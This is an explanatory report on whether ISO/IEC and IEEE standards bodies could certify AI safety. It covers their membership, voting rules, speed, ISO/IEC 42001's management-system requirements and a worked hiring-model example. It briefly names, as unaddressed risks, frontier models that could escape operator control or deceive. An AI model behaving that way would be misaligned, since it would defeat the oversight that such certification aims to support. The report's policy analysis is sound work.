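# ISO/IEC and IEEE as a basis for AI safety certification, and the obstacles of national sovereignty and geopolitics

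## What standards bodies do and what a certification regime needs

A technical standard is a published set of agreed requirements or guidance. Standards cover things like the size of freight containers, the safety of power tools and how companies keep records. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) write many of the standards used around the world. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, but checking compliance with them is a large industry. Private firms and public agencies test products, audit organisations and issue certificates to those that pass.

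ISO and IEC set up a joint committee on artificial intelligence in 2017, and IEEE now offers its own certificate for AI products. Some researchers and officials hope that this work could develop into a regime that certifies the riskiest AI systems as safe. Whether it could depends partly on what these organisations are and partly on which AI systems would be certified.

### Who the members are and who pays

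ISO dates from February 1947, a few months after representatives of 25 national standards bodies met in London. It now has members from 173 countries, with one national body representing each. The American member, ANSI, is a private association, while the Chinese member is a state agency. Under the 2026 edition of ISO's Statutes, every full member has one vote, so Luxembourg's vote counts as much as China's. A member that doesn't pay its dues can lose its vote. The Statutes also make ISO a non-governmental association under the Swiss Civil Code. Its standards are recommendations, and each member remains "free either to follow or not to follow them".

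ISO sets each member's dues in proportion to its country's national product and trade, and earns more than a third of its budget by selling standards. The secretariat in Geneva accounts for only about a fifth of the total cost of ISO's work. The organisations that manage projects or lend experts bear the rest, mostly in travel and working time. Standards therefore depend a good deal on who can spare people to write them, and in AI the people who know the largest models best tend to work for a few companies.

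The IEC is older (1906) and covers electrical and electronic technology. In its performance report for 2025, the IEC (2026) counted 89 member countries with one vote each, and 78 affiliates that may adopt many of its standards free of charge. Its income that year was 36.1 million Swiss francs, of which 13.2 million came from dues, 17.2 million from sales and royalties, and most of the rest from running testing and certification systems. The first risk it lists is that standards could become free of charge. A safety regime that relies on public trust should presumably make its requirements open to anyone, but funding standards through sales discourages this.

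IEEE is a professional association with no national members. It passed 500,000 members in 2025 (IEEE, 2025), and its standards arm admits individuals and organisations. Annual fees are $68 for an IEEE member, $4,200 for a government agency or university, and $16,000 for a corporation with revenue above $500 million (IEEE Standards Association, 2026). Individuals vote on some drafts and organisations on others. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, does not regard IEEE as truly international, because its participants come disproportionately from the United States.

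ISO, IEC and IEEE are not treaty organisations and cannot give orders to states. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency that also writes standards, has states as members. Fort nevertheless thinks ISO and IEC are more promising homes for AI standards, because the ITU is more political and critics have complained that its procedures are weak. Several large American companies walked out over those procedures. On this view, being private helps ISO and IEC get technical work done, but it also leaves them without the power to enforce their standards.

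ISO and IEC have a joint AI committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42). ISO lists ANSI as the committee's secretariat, and IEEE and the European Commission among the outside organisations with access to the committee's documents. In November 2024 the heads of SC 42's five main working groups came from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China, according to its parent committee for information technology (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024).

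### How a kettle gets its certificate

The IEC publishes a safety standard for household appliances such as electric kettles. The standard limits, for example, how much current may leak to the casing, and explains how to measure it. Someone then has to test a kettle to find out whether it meets the standard. Such checks are called conformity assessment. According to BSI, the British national standards body, this includes testing, inspection and certification, among other activities, by a first, second or third party. A manufacturer that tests its own kettle is the first party, a department store that tests the kettle before stocking it is the second, and a laboratory with no stake in the sale is the third.

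ISO defines certification as an independent body's written assurance that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. It costs more than a manufacturer's own check because certifiers are usually for-profit companies. According to *Testing laboratories*, from the IEC's certification system for electrical equipment (IECEE), sellers use it where a major market makes it worth the money or the law requires it. Likewise, few AI developers will have a commercial reason to buy a certificate unless the law or a large customer requires one.

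The kettle's buyer now relies on the certifier, and may want assurance that the certifier is competent. Accreditation is meant to provide it. An accreditation body, usually national, examines the certifier and formally recognises that it works to international standards. Accreditation is not compulsory, and ISO cautions that a certifier without it may still be reputable.

Mutual recognition can spare manufacturers from repeating tests in every country where they sell a product. IECEE's *An international system for mutual acceptance of test reports and certificates* describes an agreement under which certifiers in the participating countries accept each other's results on electrical safety. A European commission for testing electrical equipment ran the scheme until the IEC took it over in 1985. By 2025 the IEC counted 95 certifiers and 605 laboratories in it, which issued 134,387 test certificates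 that year. The stated ideal is "one product, one test, one mark, where applicable", but IECEE makes access to a market conditional on acceptance by the national authorities, retailers and buyers in it.

ISO does not issue certificates, and it forbids the use of its logo in connection with certification. A company that advertises itself as "ISO certified" has a certificate from an outside firm that audited it against an ISO standard.

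IEEE's rules, by contrast, allow it to set up groups that certify products against its standards. Its programme for AI, CertifAIEd, covers transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. As IEEE describes the process, the parties agree on the scope, work out the product's ethical risks and the criteria that apply, and evaluate the product against those criteria. The product then receives IEEE's mark. One organisation sets the criteria, authorises the assessors and provides the mark, whereas several organisations share those jobs for the kettle. IEEE also says, in advertising the programme, that AI ethics has "no generally accepted test or standard approach". The certificate's worth therefore depends largely on IEEE's own judgement of what to look for.

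### Two meanings of high-risk

CertifAIEd's four headings suit an AI product that makes decisions about people, but they are much less relevant to a model that could help someone build a weapon. People call both high-risk, which obscures a difference that matters a great deal for certification.

A high-risk system, in the sense that the European Union's AI Act has made common, is one that an organisation uses in a sensitive setting, such as sorting job applicants, scoring borrowers or deciding which emergency patient a doctor sees first. Even small, old software can be high-risk, because a wrong output can deprive someone of a job, a loan or timely treatment.

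The danger of a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, lies in what it can do, regardless of who uses it or why. Fort uses Markus Anderljung and colleagues' definition of frontier models as highly capable foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) that could have dangerous capabilities. The usual examples are serious help with a biological or cyber attack, and behaviour that escapes the operator's control. The categories overlap, since a hospital might build its triage tool on a frontier model.

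Of the two, the hiring tool is more like the kettle, because it has one job and assesses a known group of people. An assessor can run ten thousand past applications through it, count the errors, compare the error rates for men and women, and check the result against a limit fixed in advance. People may argue over the limit, since they disagree about what fairness requires, but once it is set, the measurement is fairly routine.

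Certifying a frontier model as safe is harder. It has no single intended use, so nobody can list all the conditions in which to test it. If testers fail to get a dangerous answer out of it, they have learned only that their methods did not work, and a cleverer prompt or an added software tool may succeed next month. The harms that worry people most are rare and possibly enormous, so there is no record of past failures for setting a pass mark, whereas engineers know roughly how often kettles give people shocks. The developer may also update the model soon after the assessment, while a kettle factory keeps making the same design.

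Some of what a frontier developer does is easier to certify than the model itself. Fort asks whether the science is mature enough to support each possible standard, and cites a 2024 plan by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that sorted topics in much the same way. NIST counted incident response plans and shared testing practices as ready for standardisation, but judged that techniques for interpreting and explaining what a model does still needed basic research. An auditor could therefore certify, without any scientific breakthrough, that a developer has an incident plan and has rehearsed it. Such a certificate would be worth having, but it would give little indication of whether the model is safe to release.

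### Six parts of a certification regime

A regime that certifies safety, for kettles or for AI, needs six things.

1. It needs a testable requirement, precise enough that two competent assessors who examine the same product will reach the same verdict. A limit in milliamperes qualifies. "Appropriate safeguards" does not.
2. It needs a method of assessment. For the kettle this means how many to test, with what instrument, at what voltage and for how long.
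3. The assessors must understand the technology and have no stake in the result. Independence takes some arranging when the company under assessment pays the bill.
4. Someone has to check the assessors, and be able to strip a bad one of its standing.
5. Failure has to cost something. A refusal hurts only if a regulator, an insurer or a big customer then turns the product away.
6. Other countries have to accept the result. Otherwise an honest developer repeats the exercise at every border, and a less honest one shops around for the easiest assessor.

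ISO and IEC can supply the requirement and the method. ISO's Committee on Conformity Assessment also writes the standards that certifiers follow, so ISO influences the quality of assessors even though it employs none. Consequences and acceptance abroad come mainly from governments and large buyers. Governments and buyers have had decades to get used to this arrangement for kettles, which no government considers strategically important.

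### The hopes and the doubts

Supporters of the existing standards bodies point out that they are already in place. The IEC alone coordinates some 30,000 experts, and both American and Chinese engineers already hold posts in SC 42. A new international agency would need years to assemble anything similar, if states agreed to found one at all. At a summit in Seoul in 2025, ISO, IEC and ITU issued a joint statement that, according to the IEC's summary, stressed the use of international standards to build trustworthy AI and prevent regulatory fragmentation, meaning conflicting national rules. These organisations have an interest in promoting their own standards. Fort, who has no such interest, also calls ISO and IEC the largest and best-established standards developers in the field, and judges that they have brought about real collaboration on AI.

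The first doubt about standards bodies is their speed. The IEC took an average of 32.9 months to produce a standard in 2025, and 38 per cent of those it published had taken three years or more. Fort adds that committees typically revise a standard only every five years, although they may reopen one at any time. If drafters began with the leading AI models of the day in mind, those models would have been replaced several times before the standard was published.

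The content of the standards has also disappointed people who worry about frontier models. When Fort surveyed the field in 2024, standards bodies had worked mostly on terminology and on AI in general. They had recently turned towards risk management, but had done little on frontier safety. ISO and IEC cannot fill this gap on their own initiative, because their members propose and approve the subjects they take up. Fort scores a worldwide group with SC 42's membership high on legitimacy, but low on expertise and on responsiveness, the ability to keep pace with the technology. Smaller groups of like-minded countries get the opposite scores. If Fort is right, the broad membership that would make an AI certificate acceptable in many countries also makes it harder to write a good standard for it.

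The last doubt is about authority, because ISO cannot oblige its own members to adopt a standard, let alone oblige a government to keep an uncertified model off the market. As Fort notes, lawmakers can refer to a standard in regulation, which can make its requirements binding. The obligation then comes from the state, which can set its own conditions and later withdraw the reference.

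## How ISO/IEC and IEEE write and approve a standard

Before a law or a certificate can refer to an AI standard, a committee has to write the standard and enough countries have to vote for it. ISO and IEC set out the procedure in their Directives. The latest edition (ISO/IEC, 2026) puts both organisations under one set of procedures for the first time. It took effect on 5 October 2026, and ISO (2026) describes its timetable as stricter than the old one.

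### From proposal to publication

SC 42's project ISO/IEC 42007 is meant to guide organisations that design certification schemes for AI. A scheme sets the rules for a particular kind of certificate. Voting on the proposal opened on 2 July 2024 (ISO/IEC, 2024).

National bodies choose how involved to be in each committee. Participating members (P-members) commit to voting on everything and contributing to meetings, while observers receive the documents and may comment. Only P-members vote on proposals, and they have 12 weeks to do so, which the chair may shorten to eight. Two-thirds of those voting must approve. In a committee as large as SC 42, at least five of the countries in favour must also name experts to work on the text, which screens out proposals that have support but too few people to develop them.

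The proposal for 42007 passed, and the project joined SC 42's work programme on 14 November 2024. A month earlier, in Versailles, the committee had agreed to write 42007 jointly with ISO's Committee on Conformity Assessment (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary*, 2024).

Experts in a working group then prepare a working draft. National bodies appoint them, but they take part in a personal capacity and don't have to argue their country's position. The agreed text then goes to the whole committee as a committee draft, and members have between 8 and 16 weeks to comment. ISO/IEC began this stage for 42007 on 20 November 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025), more than 16 months after the vote on the proposal opened.

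The chair normally judges, without counting votes, whether the members have reached consensus on a committee draft. The Directives define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. The chair must try in good faith to resolve such opposition, but may go ahead if that fails. In doubtful cases a two-thirds vote can settle the matter. These rules give the chair a good deal of discretion, but a chair has no vote and must set national loyalties aside. ISO lists Wael Diab, from the United States, as SC 42's chair until the end of 2027.

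The text next becomes a draft international standard. Every national body now has 12 weeks to vote on it, including those that have taken no part in the committee. ISO/IEC (2024) held this vote on ISO/IEC 12792, which classifies the information that people need about an AI system, from 23 April to 17 July 2024. A draft that passes and needs no technical changes goes straight to publication. Otherwise the committee revises it, and national bodies have another six weeks to vote on a final draft, which they can accept or reject but not alter.

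| Stage | Document | Time for votes, comments or printing |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | New work item proposal | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it |
| Preparation | Working draft | No fixed period |
| Committee | Committee draft | 8 weeks by default, 16 at most |
| Enquiry | Draft international standard | 12 weeks |
| Approval | Final draft | 6 weeks |
| Publication | International standard | Up to 6 weeks |

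Drafting and answering every comment take additional time beyond these periods. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage their work with AI, took at least 39 months from start to publication, somewhat longer than the IEC's recent average of about 33. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2020) listed it among newly started projects in September 2020. The final vote ran from 6 October to 1 December 2023 (ISO/IEC, 2023), and the standard was published on 18 December, according to its catalogue entry (ISO/IEC, 2023).

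Under the new rules, ISO and IEC automatically cancel any project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, although a committee can ask for one extension of up to a year. ISO/IEC 42001 would have come very close to that limit.

### Counting the votes

Under ISO/IEC rules, a draft international standard is approved if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments aren't counted. A final draft has to meet the same conditions.

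Suppose that 26 P-members cast votes that count, and no other country votes. If the vote is 20 to 6, the draft passes, with 77 per cent in favour and 23 per cent against. If it is 19 to 7, the draft fails. The 73 per cent in favour is above the two-thirds required, but the 27 per cent against is more than the quarter allowed.

When only P-members vote, the limit on negative votes is always stricter than the two-thirds rule. The two-thirds rule matters when other countries also vote, because it stops countries that stayed out of the work from pushing a text through without enough support from those that did it. If P-members vote 19 to 11 in favour and 20 observers all vote yes, only 22 per cent of the 50 votes are negative, but the draft still fails because just 63 per cent of the P-members support it.

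No single country has a veto, but a fairly small group can block a draft. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2024) gives the number of P-members as 40 in one place and 45 in another. If they all voted and nobody else did, 11 or 12 votes against a draft would block it. If 15 of the 45 abstained, eight would be enough. The record of the Versailles meeting names participants from the same number of EU countries, but they do not always agree. Over a proposal for guidance on the quality of generative AI's output, Germany objected while Austria and Luxembourg abstained.

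The United States, the United Kingdom and Australia also objected to that proposal and to another on assessing the reliability of AI systems. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 sent both to a ballot, even though the committee's chair and secretariat are American. A simple majority is normally enough to open a ballot, and the objectors might still have found enough allies to block a finished draft.

A country that wants to block a draft also needs a technical argument. If its reasons are not clearly technical, and it cannot agree with the committee's leaders about them, the question goes to the board that manages technical work in ISO or IEC. A government that dislikes an AI standard for political reasons therefore needs an engineer to find a technical fault in it, which shouldn't be hard if the standard is about fairness or transparency.

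The losing side still has no duty to follow the standard, but ignoring it can be awkward because the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade gives international standards a special status.

Committees have good reason to win over a blocking minority before the vote, and one way is to offer options within the standard. The Directives let a standard contain alternative requirements where countries' laws, economies or social conditions differ, provided the alternatives are few and the text treats them as equally valid. This keeps countries' support but complicates certification, because two developers could hold the same certificate after meeting different requirements, and a foreign regulator would have to check the details to find out which ones each had met.

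The Japanese Standards Association (JSA) explains a 2026 ruling on how to count votes when two committees write a standard together, as with 42007. Only votes from P-members of the lead committee, here SC 42, count towards the two-thirds. Votes from P-members of the partner committee count only towards the limit on negative votes. A country that participates in ISO's conformity assessment committee but not in SC 42 can thus help to block the guidance on AI certification, but cannot help it reach the two-thirds.

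### How IEEE votes

At IEEE a project begins with a request for authorisation, in which a sponsoring committee sets out the scope of the standard and the need for it. IEEE's Standards Board decides on the request, and an authorised project normally has about four years to finish. The request also specifies whether it will be an individual project, in which each person has one vote regardless of employer, or an entity project, in which each company, university or agency has one vote regardless of size.

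At IEEE, a working group writes the draft, and a separate ballot group, made up of those who signed up to vote, decides whether to approve it. At least 75 per cent of the ballot group must return a ballot, and at least 75 per cent of the yes and no votes must be yes. The ballot also fails if 30 per cent or more of the returned ballots are abstentions.

If 100 people join the ballot group, 80 return a ballot and 10 of those abstain, then 53 of the remaining 70 votes have to be in favour, so 18 opponents could stop the draft. The working group has to respond to their objections and circulate any that remain unresolved to the whole ballot group, so that other voters can change their minds. Once the draft has enough support, the Standards Board checks that everyone followed the procedure and gives final approval.

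Roughly a quarter of the votes can block a draft at IEEE, much as at ISO and IEC. In SC 42 that means perhaps a dozen countries, each of which is supposed to have consulted its own industry, government and public beforehand, while in the IEEE example it means eighteen individuals. IEEE tries to keep any one type of interest from dominating a ballot group, but voters don't need the backing of a country.

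An engineer at an AI company can argue for a change at IEEE and then vote on it. To influence the vote in SC 42, the same engineer must first persuade a national committee, which takes longer and may not work. A multinational has more than one chance, because its staff in different countries can join their own national committees.

The slower ISO/IEC process probably helps a certification regime, because a national body that has voted for a standard will find it harder to dismiss a foreign certificate based on it. Approval by a few dozen engineers in an IEEE ballot does not commit any country to anything.

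### Who takes part

In September 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 had more than 800 experts and at least 65 national bodies, over a third of them from developing countries. About 250 people attend a plenary meeting, half of them online.

The people who write the standards are a narrower group. At Versailles the committee reappointed 25 people to edit 27 documents. Two were from India, two from China, and none from Africa or Latin America. The committee also thanked 12 heads of working groups, of whom 11 came from Europe, North America or Japan and one from China. India was much more prominent in new work. The committee sent six proposals for new documents to a ballot, and three had an Indian nominee for editor.

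Active membership is a lot of work for a small standards body. SC 42 had 44 projects under way in 2024, and a P-member has to vote on every proposal, draft standard and final draft. If it misses a vote and doesn't respond satisfactorily to a reminder within four weeks, ISO or IEC demotes it to observer. Observers can still vote on draft standards, but their votes count only towards the limit on negative votes. Poorer countries that cannot keep up can therefore help to block a text, but have much less influence over its content.

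It is harder to tell how many of the 800 experts work for AI companies, because the committee reports its headline figures by country, not by employer. Industry's share is probably large, since a company that sells AI has more reason to pay for an expert's time than a charity does.

Civil society has little presence in SC 42. Of the 28 outside organisations that ISO lists as having formal ties to the committee, three clearly represent consumers, workers or non-profit groups: Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law. The list also includes the TIC Council, the trade association of the testing and certification firms that would earn money from AI certificates. None of the 28 can vote. Most can send experts and propose new standards, but the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law takes part only in working groups.

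Comparable figures for IEEE are scarce. Its open participation should suit campaigners whose national body isn't interested, but someone still has to fund them through months of unpaid drafting.

### Whether the process is too slow

The default periods for votes and comments on an ISO/IEC standard add up to 38 weeks, not counting the time the committee needs to write the drafts. AI models can improve greatly in about the same time. In March 2026 the leading models scored under 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test from the ARC Prize Foundation. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70 per cent with the standard setup and 100 per cent with one adapted to OpenAI's models.

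In practice, committees are slower. At Versailles, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 extended the timetables of five projects, although Britain objected to two of the extensions and Japan to a third. A classification of AI methods slipped by nine months, to April 2027. The European committees that support the EU's AI Act have missed deadlines too. Even definitions go out of date quickly. SC 42's basic vocabulary for AI dates from 2022, and by 2024 the committee was amending it to cover generative AI. The new 36-month limit will end stalled projects, but it won't produce better standards.

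Delay matters less for some AI systems than for others. The method for comparing a hiring tool's error rates for men and women will probably be much the same in three years, but a list of prompts for testing whether a frontier model can help with a cyber attack may be useless within months.

ISO and IEC also have quicker kinds of document. A technical specification is meant for subjects that are still developing. It may contain requirements, so a certifier could audit against it. After drafting, it needs a single eight-week vote with two-thirds of P-members in favour, and the limit on negative votes does not apply. The draft that lost by 19 to 7 would pass as a technical specification, and the committee may resubmit it as one. A publicly available specification, meant for urgent needs, requires only a simple majority, so it could pass by 14 to 12. SC 42 has already chosen technical specifications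 for parts of its series on testing AI.

These documents are quicker to produce partly because they need less agreement, which is a drawback if other countries are to accept the resulting certificates. A national body that voted against a specification has little reason to recommend it at home. ISO and IEC also allow competing specifications on the same subject, and a developer would be tempted to pick the one that is easiest to meet.

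Another shortcut is to adopt a text that somebody else has written. The 2026 rules replace the fast-track procedures with a single adoption process. An outside organisation first applies for recognition, which takes an eight-week vote. It can then submit a finished document, and the committee votes for four weeks on whether to consider it. If the committee agrees, the usual 12-week vote on a draft standard follows. If the comments show that the text needs immediate changes, adoption stops, but the document may still go through the ordinary stages.

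The quickest route is to adopt an outside document as a publicly available specification. The chair can start the ballot without asking the committee first, and it lasts eight weeks. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, already has formal ties to SC 42, so a safety test it publishes could conceivably become an ISO/IEC document within a few months. Someone would first have to devise a test that reliably shows whether a frontier model is dangerous, and that would be a bigger obstacle than the approval procedure.

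The most promising reply to the speed objection is to separate the slow-moving requirements from the tests. A standard could require developers to test for dangerous capabilities before release, keep records and act on the results. It could then refer to a separate list of tests that a smaller group keeps up to date. Under the Directives, the technical management board can already appoint a maintenance agency with specific authority to update a document that needs frequent changes. Committees can also publish a standard as a database.

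Fort goes further and proposes that like-minded governments work out safety thresholds for frontier models among themselves, since they are more likely to agree on how much risk to accept.

Either arrangement means the most important decisions are not made by ballot. A requirement to "test for dangerous capabilities" means very little until someone chooses the tests and the pass marks. A country that could gather a dozen allies to block a standard would have no comparable power over later updates to the list. Governments that see AI models as a source of national power are likely to fight over who sits on the maintenance agency instead.

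## What the AI standards require and what they leave out

ISO/IEC 42001 is the main AI standard for which companies can now get a certificate. It applies to organisations of any size that develop, supply or use AI. It is a management system standard, so it covers how an organisation runs its work with AI rather than how well its AI systems perform, and it sets no pass mark for those systems.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 asks of an organisation

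India adopted ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001* (2024). The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, under the same headings as ISO's standards for quality management and information security, so a company that already follows one of those can extend its procedures to AI.

Under clause 4, on context, an organisation first determines whether it develops, supplies or only uses AI, what its systems are for, and who has a stake in them. It also decides which parts of its business the management system will cover, so a certificate need not apply to the whole company. Clause 5, on leadership, requires top management to issue an AI policy, provide resources and assign responsibilities.

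Clause 6, on planning, matters most for safety. It requires procedures for assessing risks, for treating them, and for assessing how the organisation's systems could affect individuals and society, including through foreseeable misuse. Clause 7, on support, covers competent staff and proper records. Clause 8, on operation, requires the organisation to carry out its plans and repeat the assessments at planned intervals and when significant changes occur. Clause 9, on evaluation, includes internal audits and reviews by top management. Under clause 10, on improvement, an organisation that finds it has broken a requirement must correct the problem and look for the cause.

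The organisation itself decides how much risk is acceptable, because the standard requires criteria for "distinguishing acceptable from non-acceptable risks" but doesn't specify them. The organisation must consider the consequences for individuals and societies as well as for itself, and designated managers must approve any risk that remains after treatment. NIST seems to understand these clauses the same way. When it compared its own AI risk framework with the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, it matched them to a passage about "the organization's risk tolerance".

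Annex A lists 38 controls, which are measures for managing risk. One is a process for reporting concerns about the organisation's AI, and another is keeping event logs, at least while a system is in use. Twenty-five of the controls call for the organisation to document something. Annex B gives advice on each control, and an organisation does not have to explain why it departs from that advice.

An organisation also does not have to adopt every control. It chooses the measures it thinks necessary, checks them against Annex A, and writes a statement of applicability that justifies what it has included and left out. It can leave out a control because its own risk assessment found the control unnecessary. An organisation that underestimates a risk can therefore justify omitting the control that might have revealed the mistake.

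An auditor can check that the criteria exist, that the firm applied them, and that the statement of applicability matches what the staff do. Risk assessments must also be able to produce "consistent, valid and comparable results", so an auditor can object to careless ones. The auditor has much less basis for objecting that a firm tolerates too much risk.

Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Suprema wins AI governance certification for access control* that the South Korean company Suprema obtained a certificate for the AI in its biometric entry systems. The auditors examined its policies, accountability structures, risk controls and oversight. Lagonsin points out that the standard assesses how an organisation governs AI, not how well a product performs. A buyer can infer that Suprema has a procedure for dealing with recognition errors, but not how often its readers admit a stranger or whether they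 make more mistakes with some faces than with others.

### A hiring model with a valid certificate

Suppose a firm sells a model that selects job applicants for interviews. The firm tests it on 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 500 of each are qualified. The model rejects 50 of the qualified men and 100 of the qualified women, so a qualified woman is twice as likely to be rejected as a qualified man. It also accepts 50 unqualified applicants of each sex.

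The firm could still hold a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Before the test, it named fairness as an objective and decided that the model must not wrongly reject more than 25 per cent of qualified applicants in any group. Annex B suggests that organisations define "acceptable error rates", but leaves the figure to them. The model wrongly rejects 20 per cent of qualified women, which is within the limit. The firm records the result, describes the harm to rejected applicants in its impact assessment, sets up a complaints channel and has a manager accept the remaining risk. If the rest of its management system is in order, a certifier has no reason to refuse the certificate.

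A stricter limit might not change the outcome. At 15 per cent the model would fail the firm's own test, and the guidance in Annex B would be to reconsider the system's use or manage its deficiencies. The firm might tell customers to have a person review the rejected applications, and keep selling the model. A certifier could refuse certification if the firm had ignored its own procedures or made no attempt to comply with discrimination law, because the AI policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements. But discrimination law often doesn't set a numerical limit either.

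Under a product standard with a numerical threshold, an outside laboratory could fail the model whatever the firm's managers thought of the risk. For this to work, the standard would have to define a qualified applicant, which errors to measure, the maximum error rate and when to repeat the test. It would also need a minimum sample size. With 100 wrongful rejections among 500 qualified women, the true rate probably lies between 16.5 and 23.5 per cent, so the model clearly breaks a 15 per cent limit. With 10 among 50, the range is roughly 9 to 31 per cent, and the model might pass or fail by luck.

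Someone would still have to choose the threshold, and the same test results can pass or fail depending on the choice.

| Possible limit | This model's result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| At least 85% of all decisions correct | 87.5% | Pass |
| Women selected at no less than four-fifths of the men's rate | 45% of women and 50% of men, a ratio of 0.9 | Pass |
| No more than 15% of qualified applicants wrongly rejected in any group | 10% of men, 20% of women | Fail |
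| Qualified women no more than 1.25 times as likely as qualified men to be rejected | 2 times | Fail |

US federal agencies adopted the four-fifths figure in 1978 as a rule of thumb for spotting discrimination in hiring. The rule is reasonable, but no calculation shows that the figure should be four-fifths rather than three-quarters.

Each limit also protects some people to the disadvantage of others. Overall accuracy gives equal weight to a wrongly rejected applicant and a wasted interview. If the firm lowers the score that applicants need, it will reject fewer qualified women, but employers will have to interview more unqualified people. It can't lower the score for women alone, because US law forbids different cut-off scores for men and women in employment tests. If a larger share of the men were qualified, equal error rates would lead to unequal selection rates, so the firm would have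 to decide which of the two to equalize.

Engineers can work out these consequences, but they have no special authority to decide how many wasted interviews are acceptable to give one candidate a fair chance. People and countries disagree about that. Two-thirds of a committee will agree much more readily that every organisation should have a limit than on what the limit should be, which is probably one reason ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the limits to each organisation.

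### The documents around ISO/IEC 42001

According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, SC 42 asked two working groups in October 2019 to study how to express requirements and acceptance criteria for AI systems, as opposed to traditional ones. Most of what SC 42 has published since helps people describe, measure or manage AI. Its overview of trustworthiness explicitly excludes levels of trustworthiness from its scope.

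An auditor can fail an organisation for breaking a requirement, which ISO and IEC express with "shall", but not for ignoring guidance, which they express with "should". iTeh's *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, an online standards seller's catalogue, reproduces the scopes of about forty documents published by the committee of that name. Only four are described there as setting requirements: ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on managing data quality, a specification on software testing, and ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for certifiers.

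The table groups the most relevant documents by purpose. The stages come from ISO's project list of June 2026. "TS" marks a technical specification and "TR" a technical report, which only provides information.

| Document | Subject | What it provides | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22989 | Terms and concepts | Definitions | Published, with an amendment on generative AI in draft |
| 23894 | Risk management | Guidance | Published |
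| 42005 | Impact assessment | Guidance | Published |
| TS 4213 | Performance of classifiers | Measurement methods | Published, with a broader revision in draft |
| 24029-2 | Robustness, by formal methods | Methodology | Published |
| 24029-3 | Robustness, by statistical methods | Methodology | Draft standard |
| TS 42119-2 | Testing AI systems | Requirements and guidance | Published |
| TS 42119-3 | Verification and validation | Guidance | Final draft |
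| TS 42119-7 | Red teaming | Guidance | Early drafting |
| TS 42119-8 | Testing generative text systems | Requirements and guidance | Early drafting |
| TR 5469 | Functional safety | Description of risks and methods | Published |
| TS 22440-1 | Functional safety | Requirements | Committee draft |

ISO/IEC 42001 takes its vocabulary from 22989. The guidance in 23894 and 42005 helps an organisation carry out the risk and impact assessments that 42001 requires, but a firm can ignore both and still be certified if it meets the requirements in some other way. ISO/IEC 42007, the guidance for people who design certification schemes, is still a draft. *International Standards on AI*, from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), gives 3 November 2026 as the closing date for comments.

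TS 4213 is the most useful document for the hiring model because it specifies how to measure the performance of a system that sorts cases into classes. An assessor could use its method but would have to find the limit elsewhere.

The robustness series covers whether a neural network keeps giving the right answer when its input changes slightly. Formal methods aim to prove this for every input within a defined range, while statistical methods estimate it from samples. A proof is better, but it becomes very hard to produce as networks get larger, so it is of little help with the biggest language models.

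Numerical limits are most familiar in functional safety, which covers equipment that has to work correctly to keep people safe, such as the sensor that stops a robot arm when someone comes too close. IEC 61508, the basic standard, divides safety functions into four levels. At the highest, a function that operates continuously must fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours. iTeh's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) summarises TR 5469, which describes ways of using AI in such equipment. TS 22440-1 will add requirements, and according to *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN, engineers are to use it together with the existing functional safety standards. This may eventually give some AI in machinery a numerical limit to meet, but a general-purpose model has no single safety function whose failures an engineer could count.

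### What IEEE adds

IEEE has a family of standards on the ethics of autonomous systems, numbered from 7000. IEEE 7000, published in 2021, sets out a design process. A project team asks the people a product will affect what they value, ranks those values and turns them into requirements that engineers can trace through the design. Other standards in the series each cover one concern, such as privacy (7002), algorithmic bias (7003) or fail-safe design (7009).

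IEEE 7001, on transparency, is closer to a product standard. It defines levels from 0 to 5 for what a system must be able to show different audiences, including users and accident investigators. An assessor can find out which level a product has reached, but somebody else still has to set the threshold, such as the level a hospital robot ought to reach.

CertifAIEd, IEEE's certificate for AI products, has its own criteria in four areas. IEEE sums up transparency as clear and explainable choices in design and operation. Accountability means that people and organisations remain answerable for what the system does. The criteria on algorithmic bias cover systematic errors that lead to unfair outcomes, and those on privacy cover respect for people's private lives and data.

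IEEE describes the assessment as a collaboration between the developer's team and authorised experts. For the hiring model, the assessor would presumably ask what explanation a rejected applicant gets, who answers for mistakes, how the firm tested for bias and what happens to the CVs. The assessor would be examining the product much more closely than an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor has to, and would find it hard to overlook the gap between men and women.

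The mark is still hard for outsiders to interpret. The criteria depend on each product's risks, so two products may carry the same mark after meeting different criteria. IEEE acknowledges that compliance on "soft or socio-technical attributes" is hard to demonstrate.

### Dangerous capabilities, deception and loss of control

Annex C of ISO/IEC 42001 lists seven sources of risk: complex environments, lack of transparency, the level of automation, machine-learning data, hardware faults, problems in the system's life cycle, and the maturity of the technology. It doesn't list dangerous capabilities, deception by the model or loss of control. The listed sources are only suggestions, and a conscientious frontier developer could cover these three risks in its own risk assessment. The developer would also decide what counts as dangerous, how to look for it and when to hold back a model.

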